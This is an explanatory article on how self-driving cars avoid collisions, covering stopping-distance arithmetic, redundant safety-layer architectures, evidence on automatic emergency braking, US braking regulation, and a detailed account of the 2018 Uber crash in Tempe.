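# Self-driving cars: how onboard collision avoidance works, and whether separate safety systems can be trusted

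## What collision avoidance has to do, and what a separate safety system is

In a self-driving car, computers do the steering, accelerating and braking. Collision avoidance is the part of that work meant to keep the car from hitting other vehicles, cyclists, walls and, above all, pedestrians, who have nothing around them to absorb the impact. It ranges from slowing down beside a row of parked cars to braking as hard as the tyres allow.

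Many manufacturers use one system to drive the car and a second to check the first, brake for it or take over from it. The second system is a safety layer, meaning any onboard system that is separate from the software that chooses the car's path and whose job is to prevent or soften collisions. The driving software is large and partly learned from data, so nobody can test it on every street. A smaller system with only one job is easier to examine, and in principle both systems would have to fail at once before anyone got hurt. That reasoning holds only if the two systems fail at different times and the second system's command reaches the brakes.

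### One driving cycle

An automated car senses, predicts, plans and acts many times a second. Cameras, radar (which measures distance and speed with radio waves) and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) collect raw data. The perception system uses the data to detect objects, estimate their positions and speeds, and usually label them, for example as "pedestrian" or "truck". The prediction system estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. The planner then chooses a trajectory, meaning the path and speed the car will follow, and controllers turn it into steering angle and brake pressure.

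Suppose a man steps out from behind a parked van. A sensor has to have some part of him in view. The perception software has to detect him as an object, and it may need several readings in a row to rule out noise. The prediction software has to give him a path that crosses the car's, the planner has to choose a trajectory that brakes, and the brakes have to build up pressure. Every step takes time, and an error in one step can carry into the next. If perception misses the man, the planner can choose a trajectory that would be safe only if he weren't there.

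### Speed, delay and fifteen metres

Put the man 15 m ahead of a car doing 30 mph, which is 13.4 m/s, and let the car brake at 7 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road. If *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the brakes bite and *a* the deceleration, the car needs

stopping distance = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

The first term is the distance the car travels before braking begins, and the second is the distance it travels while braking. With a delay of half a second, the total is 6.7 + 12.8 = 19.5 m, which is 4.5 m too long.

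| Speed | Delay | Distance needed before braking starts | Outcome at 15 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 0.5 s | 6.7 m | Hits the man at about 8 m/s (18 mph) |
| 30 mph | 1.5 s | 20.1 m | Hits him at 13.4 m/s, with the brakes not yet on |
| 20 mph | 0.5 s | 4.5 m | Stops after about 10 m |
| 20 mph | 1.5 s | 13.4 m | Hits him at about 7.6 m/s (17 mph) |

In the last row, a car that takes three times as long to react at 20 mph hits the man slightly less hard than the faster-reacting car does at 30 mph. To avoid hitting him at 30 mph, the car would have to start braking within about 0.16 seconds. With the half-second delay, it could avoid hitting him at any speed up to about 25 mph.

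So the car's speed before anyone appeared can matter more than the braking afterwards, and the planner normally sets that speed. A safety layer that acts only in the last second has to start from that speed. Late braking still helps. In the first row, it removes about two thirds of the impact energy.

On 23 January 2026, an unoccupied Waymo robotaxi struck a nine-year-old who was crossing midblock in a school zone in Santa Monica, according to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) by the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, opened its own investigation and noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Carscoops (2026) gave the impact speed as 6 mph and reported Waymo's statement that its system had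 reacted faster than a human would have. Even a fast reaction leaves open whether the car should have been going more slowly past double-parked vehicles at drop-off time.

### Who is driving: the levels of automation

The industry takes its vocabulary from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts cars' driving features into six levels according to who performs the driving task. That task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to it.

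| Level | Who drives while the feature is on | Who deals with it when the feature cannot go on |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Human | Human |
| 1, driver assistance | Human, with help on steering or speed | Human |
| 2, partial automation | Human, who supervises while the system steers and controls speed | Human |
| 3, conditional automation | System, within set conditions | Human, when the system asks |
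| 4, high automation | System, within set conditions | System |
| 5, full automation | System, without such limits | System |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. The human remains responsible for driving, even if the car seems to be managing by itself or the human stops watching the road. Under European legal text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, assistance systems likewise support the driver but do not replace them, and only an automated driving system may let the driver disengage from the task. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task while it is engaged.

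At Level 3, a human may look away but has to be ready to take over, and the system has to keep driving for at least several seconds after it asks them to. BMW sold such a feature for motorway traffic jams. Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, reports that the company has left it off the facelifted 7 Series for lack of demand but is still developing it. Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* reports that Mercedes has also stepped back from Level 3 for now, while robotaxis are spreading.

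Automatic emergency braking brakes by itself when it predicts an imminent collision. SAE International does not assign it a level of driving automation, because it intervenes for a moment and then leaves the driving to whoever was doing it before. From Level 3 upwards, however, SAE counts crash avoidance as part of the automated driving system. A "separate" safety layer in a robotaxi is therefore separate from the planner but may still be part of the automated driving system. If emergency braking misses a pedestrian in an ordinary car, an attentive driver may still brake, but in a car with nobody at the wheel, the remaining protection has to come from another onboard system.

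Regulators are starting to set a standard for that situation. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026. The rules require these systems to drive at least as well as a competent human. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, the draft UN regulation counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying treaty object.

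When a car cannot safely carry on, it needs to reach a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. At Level 3 the human may have to bring the car to this condition, while at Level 4 the automated driving system does it. In one SAE example, a driverless car with a failure turns on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons help. If a failure is so severe that the automated driving system can no longer control the car, a more basic vehicle function may bring the car to a controlled stop along its path. SAE calls this a failure mitigation strategy and distinguishes it from a minimal risk condition.

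The term is loose. A 2022 post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society describes it as basically where a vehicle stops and what it does while stopped. Drafting notes on the UN rules, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, list stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot as possible end states. A parking spot is a safer place to stop than the middle lane of a motorway, but to reach one the car must keep driving with whatever perception still works after the failure.

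### Where a safety layer can sit

The simplest arrangement bypasses most of the driving cycle. A small program uses data from a radar or camera to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes, regardless of the planner's chosen trajectory. Automatic emergency braking can work this way. If it has its own sensors, errors in the main perception system do not affect it. However, it acts only at the last moment, when the main system has already set the car's speed, and it can usually only brake.

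A checker sits one step earlier, between planning and acting. It approves or rejects the planner's proposals but does not drive the car. Waymo's validation layer over its learned driver is broadly of this type. *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a monitoring system tests each proposed trajectory against its own model of the surroundings. The monitor can approve an unsafe trajectory (a missed hazard) or reject a sound one (a needless intervention). Having its own model matters because a checker that relies on the planner's list of objects can catch a bad path around a known pedestrian, but can't detect a pedestrian missing from the list.

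Voting goes further by running several complete driving systems. In the version that Drago and colleagues model, three channels each turn sensor data into driving commands, and two simple voting units forward a command that at least two channels support. The channels run different software so that one bug does not make them all fail, but this means that even healthy channels can disagree. For example, one might steer around an obstacle where another would brake. The voters therefore look for similar outputs, not identical ones, and if they find no majority, the car carries out a stored stopping manoeuvre. The danger is that two faulty channels might agree, in which case the voters would forward the wrong command.

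Voting is easier on a yes-or-no question such as whether to brake now, and an example from BMW shows why engineers like it. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) explains the reasoning behind the company's Level 3 system with simplified numbers. Its example allows one failure in two million encounters with a vehicle stopped partly across the lane. Proving that directly would take about two million trials without a miss, which nobody can stage. So the paper's design gives camera, radar and lidar a channel each and brakes when two of the three request it, which means that one sensor's mistake can't cause or prevent an emergency stop on its own.

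Their arithmetic uses 1,000 recorded encounters with pedestrians, in which the three sensors miss the pedestrian zero times, once and twice. Allowing for the small sample, they estimate the chances of a miss at 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. The vote fails when at least two sensors miss together, so if the misses are independent

*p* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

or about one in 91,000. Testing the whole car without looking inside would take around 100,000 successful stops to support the same figure, a hundred times the data.

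Nearly all of that gain depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose that heavy spray blinds two of them together once in 10,000 encounters. The vote would then fail about ten times as often, and a sample of 1,000 encounters would most likely contain no such event. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes two supposedly separate systems fail together. Werling and colleagues assume independence in a first analysis and later examine dependence between the sensors.

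The remaining position is the fallback, a second system that can drive or stop the car when the first one fails or a checker rejects its output. It usually runs all the time, so that a stopping trajectory is ready when the car needs one. The hard part is deciding when to switch to it. *The Safety Shell* (2023), a proposal for choosing among several driving channels, delays the fallback until close to the last moment when it can still work, in case one of the channels finds a safe way to continue. This avoids many needless stops, but an error in estimating that last moment uses up the safety margin.

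These arrangements can be used together. Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024* describes an industry working group that compared designs for highly automated driving and found that the most suitable ones combined a driving system, a checker and a fallback. Making the parts independent enough of each other was a key challenge in building these designs.

Any combination of systems needs arbitration, a rule that decides which command reaches the brakes and steering when the systems disagree. In the simplified BMW design, a "Comfort Channel" drives, and the emergency channels act only if it has not responded sufficiently and two of them request braking. In the checker design that Drago and colleagues describe, the main system's commands go through until the monitor finds them unsafe. If a single sensor can trigger full braking, its false alarms cause emergency stops with traffic behind, but if the rule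 requires confirmation, the emergency system will not brake for a real pedestrian whom only one sensor has detected.

### What an onboard system optimises, if anything

An objective is the quantity a system is designed or trained to maximise, such as progress, comfort or distance from obstacles. Many planners have one in explicit form, as a cost function that engineers write by hand. In a toy version,

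cost = *A* × time lost + *B* × harshness of braking and steering + *C* × risk of collision

The planner generates many candidate trajectories, scores each with a cost function and picks the one with the lowest score. Driving past 50 m of parked cars at 20 mph instead of 30 takes about 1.9 seconds longer. Whether the car slows down depends on the weights *A* and *C* and on what the risk term includes. If it includes only objects that perception has already detected, the planner assigns no risk to a street that appears empty and always chooses 30 mph.

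A learned policy uses no such formula on the road. Engineers train a neural network to imitate human drivers, or to earn a high score in simulation. They use that objective during training, and afterwards the network just turns inputs into outputs. In an end-to-end network, a single trained model turns sensor data into a trajectory or driving commands. Engineers can't look up how such a network trades two seconds against a small chance of hitting someone, so they have to infer it from how the car behaves.

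Some safety layers follow fixed rules instead of optimising. In the simplified BMW design, each emergency channel requests braking if an object in the lane is closer than a safe distance, which depends on speed. Werling and colleagues deliberately keep the rule simple and leave comfort out of it. Such a rule is easy to inspect, but even when it works correctly, it can request braking too late to prevent a collision. At 30 mph with a half-second delay, the stopping distance is 19.5 m, so the car hits the man who appears at 15 m even though the rule requests braking immediately. A different rule could cap the car's speed beside parked vehicles, but it would also slow the car on all the streets where nobody steps out.

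*Verifiable Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, a University of Illinois research group's outline of its work, argues for separating the system that gets a car to its destination from the one that keeps it from hitting anything. The group argues that spreading both responsibilities through the same software makes the optimisation goals ill-formed. Its example is a neural network that detects and classifies objects in one step, so that confusion about what an object is can cause an error about whether it is there. A car really only has to be right about whether an object is there to avoid hitting it. The argument is persuasive up to a point, but a safety system that ignores what objects are may also brake hard for a drifting plastic bag.

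### How a separate layer can let people down

- It can share the driving system's blind spot. If both depend on one camera and low sun dazzles it, neither detects the man.
- Another system can overrule it, or people can switch it off, as Uber did with the factory-fitted emergency braking on the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.
- It can act correctly on a wrong picture. A rule that releases the brakes once the lane is clear will release them when perception has merely lost track of the man.
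- It can pursue a badly chosen objective. A layer that engineers tune mainly to avoid false alarms will hold back in some real emergencies too.

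## Automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars

Automatic emergency braking is by far the most common safety layer on the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reported in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2 December 2026) that 20 manufacturers had finished fitting the system to nearly all the vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States. In these cars the system guards against a human driver's mistakes, and police crash reports give a rough measure of how much safety it adds.

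### From detection to full braking

An emergency braking system repeats a short calculation many times a second. For each object it detects, it checks whether the object and the car are on course to meet. If they are, it works out how long that will take:

time to collision = distance ÷ closing speed

A car doing 30 mph (13.4 m/s) would reach a man standing 40 m ahead in about three seconds. As that time runs out, a typical system sounds a warning, then brakes lightly, then brakes fully. Mistakes in the early stages do little harm, such as annoying the driver with a needless beep, but a needless full stop can get the car hit from behind.

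Full braking comes late because people are hard to predict. Dividing the stopping distance from the previous section by the car's speed gives the latest time to collision at which the system can decide to brake and still avoid the crash:

*t* + *v*/2*a*

Suppose the car is in the middle of a lane 3.5 m wide, and a man is walking towards the road at 1.4 m/s, on course to be hit by the middle of the bonnet. The car again brakes at 7 m/s² after a delay of half a second.

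| Speed | Latest time to decide | Where the man is at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 1.1 s before impact | Just off the kerb |
| 30 mph | 1.5 s before impact | 0.3 m short of the kerb |
| 45 mph | 1.9 s before impact | 1 m short of the kerb |

At 30 mph, to avoid hitting a man who steps into the road, the system would have to brake while he is still on the pavement. Nearly everyone who walks up to a kerb stops there, so a car that braked for all of them would be undriveable in a busy street. If the system waits until he steps off, it has 1.25 seconds left, and the car hits him at about 14 mph. He is much more likely to survive that than a crash at 30 mph.

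Designers can accept this because a driver is supposed to be watching too. A driver may notice that the man is looking at his phone and slow down well before the system has reason to act.

### How many pedestrian crashes it prevents

The best-known estimate comes from IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022). Cars with pedestrian braking had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes and 30% fewer pedestrian injury crashes than cars without it. The underlying paper, *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk*, compared otherwise similar cars by using models on which the system was optional.

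*Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), a newer and much larger study, found a smaller effect. It comes from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and the US government pool their data. Nine manufacturers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023, and analysts matched them with police reports from 16 states. Pedestrian braking cut frontal injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 8.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.6% to 13.2%. For fatal or serious crashes, the reduction was 10.0%, with a wider interval of 1.5% to 17.8%.

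Ordinary emergency braking did far better against other vehicles than against pedestrians. It cut rear-end crashes by 49.1%, and fatal or serious ones by 41.8%. PARTS also found that the overall reduction in rear-end crashes grew from 45.5% in the oldest cars to 51.6% in the newest, but found no statistically significant improvement over time for pedestrians. One possible reason for the gap, suggested by the kerb example, is that a car ahead is large, already in the lane and unlikely to leave it sideways, so the system can start reacting several seconds before impact.

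Nobody knows how many miles each of these cars drove, so PARTS used a method called quasi-induced exposure. It compares pedestrian crashes with a type of crash that the braking system should not affect, in this case being hit from behind. If *P* is the number of pedestrian crashes and *R* the number of times cars were hit from behind, then

reduction = 1 − (*P*/*R* with the system) ÷ (*P*/*R* without it)

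If equipped cars have 90 pedestrian crashes for every 1,000 times they are hit from behind, and unequipped cars have 100, the reduction is 10%.

The assumption about *R* is the weak point, because a system that brakes needlessly may cause some of those crashes from behind, which would make it look better at protecting pedestrians than it is. If needless braking raised *R* by 5% in equipped cars, a measured reduction of 8.5% would correspond to a true reduction of about 4%. PARTS cites studies using miles travelled in support of the method, but acknowledges that the control may have limitations.

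PARTS also differed from the IIHS study in including cyclists, covering 168 models and correcting for the fact that newer cars crash less anyway. Buyers who pay extra for a safety option may also be more careful drivers, which would make the system look more effective than it is in the IIHS comparison. But PARTS recorded only whether a car left the factory with the system, so any cars whose owners had switched it off would lower its estimate. Even so, PARTS's upper limit is less than half of 27%, and its estimate, the lower of the two, seems safer to assume for the cars now on the road.

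### Darkness and reflective clothing

IIHS found no difference in crash risk on unlit roads at night between cars with and without pedestrian braking. PARTS found no significant variation with lighting, but its pedestrian sample may have been too small to reveal one.

Track tests agree with the IIHS result, though the systems are improving. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reports that four of the first 23 vehicles tested earned the top rating and more than half got a basic score or no credit. The American Automobile Association (AAA) repeated its 2019 night tests six years later, using the same procedures so that the results would be comparable, according to its *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025). ConsumerAffairs' *Pedestrian safety tech improving, but still inconsistent at night, AAA finds* reports that night-time performance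 rose from 0% to 60%, and that most pedestrian deaths happen after dark.

Darkness makes it harder for the driver to see a pedestrian and for the camera to detect one. This is a common-cause failure in an ordinary car, so the backup braking is weakest when the driver most needs it. Crash figures that combine day and night don't show this.

IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reported that reflective clothing meant to make people stand out to drivers could hide them from the braking system. Automotive Dive names the cars as the 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. Two of the three systems could not detect people in reflective clothing, according to Streetsblog USA's *Alarming Report Shows That Two Auto Braking Systems Can't See People* (2025). In AAA's tests, high-visibility clothing helped some systems detect the pedestrian but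 stopped others from detecting the pedestrian at all.

### One false alarm in a million

A system that assesses the scene ten times a second makes 36,000 assessments an hour. If one in a million of these wrongly triggers the brakes, the car will brake hard for no reason about once every 28 hours of driving. Someone who drives for an hour a day would experience this about once a month, and a million such drivers would experience it 36,000 times a day in total.

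Real emergencies are much rarer. If the same driver needs the system to save a pedestrian once in 20 years, it will brake needlessly about 260 times for each useful stop. Reducing that to one needless stop per useful stop would require the system to make only about one such error in 260 million judgements.

Requiring three positive readings in a row before the car brakes filters out many momentary errors, but a shadow that looks like a person in one camera image will probably look like one in the next. The two extra readings also take 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels another 2.7 m. Engineers can instead raise the confidence level required for braking, but the system will then miss more people who are partly hidden, oddly dressed or badly lit.

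In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs after 278 complaints that the cars had braked with nothing in the way. Manufacturers have also recalled cars for needless braking, saying it raises the risk of a crash from behind, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

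Missed hazards attract less attention than needless braking. Owners notice when the car stops for no reason and may complain, but if the system fails to brake for a pedestrian, the crash looks like the driver's fault. This probably pushes manufacturers towards systems that don't brake when the evidence of a hazard is unclear. That is defensible when the system backs up an attentive driver, but it is a poor choice for a car in which no human is watching the road.

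### The American rule and the industry's objection

In May 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks and sets minimum performance levels for it. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), the agency estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year and prevent more than 24,000 injuries.

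The regulation, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR), requires pedestrian braking to work at any speed between 6.2 and 45.3 mph. In track tests, the car must not touch the pedestrian mannequin. Some tests take place in near darkness, at 0.2 lux or less, with low beams and high beams tested separately. The other test conditions are favorable, with a dry, nearly level surface, clean sensors, no rain or fog, and no driving towards a low sun.

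The standard also has two tests for needless braking, in which the system must add less than 0.25 g of deceleration. One uses the kind of steel plate that road crews lay over trenches and that can confuse a radar. Two track tests can't show whether a system makes one error in a million judgements or one in a hundred million. NHTSA accepts that the tests aren't comprehensive and relies on investigations and recalls to catch problems the tests miss.

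Manufacturers are not allowed to give the driver an off switch, except for police vehicles, towing and some off-road driving. They may let the system turn off while another vehicle system that would interfere with it is active. This kind of exception matters for self-driving cars because a developer may want to turn off the original braking system while its own software drives, as Uber did with Volvo's.

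The United Nations minimum is less strict. UN Regulation 152 allows the car to hit the pedestrian target in some tests if it has slowed enough. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to document GRVA/2019/16* describes a revision that lowered the permitted impact speed to match the existing limit for hitting another car. The regulation applies to cars that have the system, and each country decides whether to make it compulsory.

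American carmakers mainly object to the ban on any contact. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, argued that it would force systems to brake earlier and on weaker evidence, causing more needless braking. In the Alliance's simulation of a pedestrian emerging from behind an obstruction, the car had to respond within 0.35 seconds, which the group considered too fast for a human driver behind it. Volkswagen added that pedestrians may change course and avoid the collision themselves. Volkswagen and Toyota asked NHTSA to allow contact at low speeds, such as those up to 6.2 mph.

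NHTSA refused to allow low-speed contact. It replied that the companies had no data showing that needless braking would increase, and that one car in its 2023 tests had already avoided the pedestrian mannequin every time. The agency estimates that even an impact below 5 mph carries a 75% chance of a minor injury. It calculated that allowing low-speed contact would result in one additional death and more than 2,200 additional injuries a year, nearly all minor.

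Neither NHTSA nor the industry had measured how often cars would brake needlessly under the requirement. NHTSA assumed in its cost-benefit analysis that the rate would not change from its present level. The industry is right that a system that brakes earlier has to rely more on predicting what people will do. But manufacturers can also gain time by detecting people sooner and building up brake pressure faster, neither of which requires more prediction. The car that passed the pedestrian tests shows that a system can meet the no-contact requirement on a track, but the tests did not measure how often that car would brake needlessly in a year of ordinary driving.

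The Alliance challenged the rule in court in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the following month, and it was still on hold in April 2026, according to Harris and colleagues. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* attributes the proposal to preliminary tests in which 2025 models still had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. Despite the title, the 2029 deadline stands unless the agency finalizes the proposal. The agency is also asking for data on needless braking, which it did not have when it wrote the rule.

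Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The group found it especially confusing because the same government department is speeding up the deployment of self-driving cars, which use automatic braking to avoid crashes.

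## Uber in Tempe, 2018: emergency braking suppressed and switched off

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo XC90 that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. Uber had added its own experimental automated driving system to the 2017 Volvo and was testing it on public roads, with an operator in the driver's seat to step in if it failed. The car's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, was switched off at the time.

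Uber's emergency braking, Volvo's braking system and the operator could each have made up for a mistake by the driving software. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains why none of them stopped the car.

### The last 5.6 seconds

Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue from the central median, well away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting. Uber's car was in the right-hand lane, traveling close to the 45 mph limit. It had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and its system registered no sensor faults.

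| Time before impact | Speed | Uber's label for Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 s | 45 mph | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 45 mph | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
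| 2.6 s | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |
| 0.2 s | 40 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

The car hit her at 39 mph. It had slowed slightly, mostly because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

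The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. She was about 107 m away 5.6 seconds before impact, and by the stopping-distance formula a car at that speed needs about 38 m, including half a second's delay. The system failed to predict where she would go.

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal that depended on its label. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. An unknown object got no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk got no goal either. The software could still use a pedestrian's movement to predict that they would cross, but only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian, and it never gave Herzberg that label.

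Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's past positions and, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, treated the pedestrian as a brand new object. The radar had estimated her speed 5.6 seconds before impact, but when the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her speed as unknown. The NTSB does not give Uber's reason for this design. One possible reason is that a changed label may mean the software has confused two objects, so the old positions could belong to something else.

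Keeping the pedestrian's tracking history might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, her classification had stayed the same long enough for the software to use some of that history. It still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, because it assumed that vehicles and bicycles would do so. Judging by the width of the lanes, she must have moved about 9 m sideways in 5.6 seconds, a brisk walking pace. A tracker that ignored her classification and extrapolated from her movement could have predicted the collision.

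The planner finally responded to the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact, with a plan to pass her on the right. She was walking to the right, so the plan would have worked only if she had stood still. It was no longer possible 0.3 seconds later.

### One second without braking

Uber's system now classed the situation as an emergency, meaning that avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. This triggered "action suppression," in which the system held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this second began.

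Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because of false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. Uber had some reason to worry about sudden stops. In 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents that its cars had in self-driving mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, another vehicle rear-ended the Uber car, though the NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking.

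After the one-second delay, the system checked whether braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. If it could, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If it couldn't, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually, and it would not brake hard to soften the impact. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, with the car less than 4 m from Herzberg.

Early coverage by KQED quoted the NTSB's preliminary finding that Uber's cars did not perform emergency braking under computer control, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior." The final report shows that the cars could brake quite hard, but only after the delay and only if braking would prevent the crash.

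The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 m from Herzberg when suppression began. The table shows estimates of how fast it would have hit her if it had started braking then, assuming the brakes responded at once and she was still in the way when it arrived.

| Braking from 1.2 s before impact | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at Uber's limit of 5 m/s³ | About 31 mph |
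| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³ | About 22 mph |
| The car's full braking of 9 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³ | About 13 mph |

Removing the delay alone would have made only a modest difference, because Uber limited how quickly braking could increase, and the brakes needed more than a second to reach full force. That limit makes for a comfortable ride, but it also applied in this emergency. A car braking as hard as its tyres allowed would have hit the pedestrian with about a tenth of the energy.

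### Why Volvo's braking was off

Volvo's system, City Safety, worked normally when a person drove the car. It switched off automatically whenever Uber's system took over, and Volvo had given Uber the access to arrange this. Both companies gave the NTSB two reasons. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each system could mistake the other's signals for its own. The car's brake module also had no rule for choosing between the two systems if both sent it a braking command. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber officials explained more broadly that Volvo had designed the car for a human driver and that Uber could not at the time build its own system on top of Volvo's.

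The second reason is that there was no rule for deciding between the two systems, and Uber dealt with this by disabling Volvo's. That choice is harder to defend because Uber's own emergency braking was not as good. Volvo's system could brake at full force, and would do so even just to soften a collision. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without replacing everything it could do.

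Switching off automatic emergency braking broke no federal safety standard in 2018, because none required it. Congress ordered such a requirement in November 2021, according to NHTSA.

### What Volvo's simulations can show

After the crash, Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done in 20 versions of Herzberg's crossing, with different walking speeds and angles based on video from the car. The simulations assumed that nobody in the car reacted. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. City Safety would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it.

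In the 17 runs without a collision, the car slowed enough for Herzberg to walk out of its path before it reached her. The result can therefore depend on a small delay in the car's arrival, or on her pace. Every run had her walking in a straight line at constant speed. In the actual crash, she looked over her shoulder at the car about a second before it hit her, and a person who sees a car coming may stop or run.

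The model also assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. In the simulation, City Safety detected the pedestrian at 50 m, as soon as she was fully within radar range and the camera's field of view. A car travelling at 45 mph covers 50 m in 2.5 seconds, so the simulated warning sounds as soon as she is within range. Real systems perform worse in the dark, as IIHS's crash figures showed, although Mill Avenue had street lights.

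Two of the NTSB's figures for City Safety are also hard to reconcile with the simulation. The system worked for pedestrians at up to 43 mph, but the car was traveling at between 43 and 45 mph for most of the last six seconds. The system could slow the car by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist, but going from about 43 mph to under 10 mph requires a reduction of more than 30 mph. The final report does not explain the difference.

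Volvo's runs show that braking at about 1.4 seconds could have been early enough across a range of plausible walking speeds. The result of 17 out of 20 doesn't mean Herzberg would have had an 85% chance of surviving, because Volvo chose the 20 versions to cover the uncertainty about one crossing. Volvo also had an interest in showing that its product worked.

Physical tests support a more cautious version of the claim. Thatcham Research, a British centre that tests cars for insurers, drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the speed of the Tempe crash towards a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, had found that a Volvo with the same generation of technology avoided a crossing adult at speeds up to 37 mph. David Zuby, IIHS's chief research officer, told Claims Journal (2018) that it was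 "possible" Herzberg would have survived if the system had been able to intervene. The evidence supports at least that, and the system would probably have made the impact much slower.

### The operator as a safety layer

With Volvo's system switched off and Uber's own emergency braking suppressed, the operator was the main protection in an emergency. She could see the road herself and brake at full force, so the software's misclassification of Herzberg did not have to affect her response.

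The car's operator was watching a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, including once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of Mill Avenue. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after.

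An attentive driver would probably have stopped. The car came out of a curve onto a straight stretch 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 74 m from Herzberg. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time. That estimate looks conservative, because the car needed about 21 m to stop from 44 mph, so the driver could have waited roughly 2.6 seconds before braking.

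But Uber relied on the operator to monitor the driving system under conditions in which people monitor poorly. The operator had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. The NTSB cites decades of research on "automation complacency", the tendency to stop checking a machine that rarely fails. Researchers have found it in aviation, air traffic control and shipping. As a driving system improves, its operator tends to get worse at noticing its failures and so to become a less reliable safety layer.

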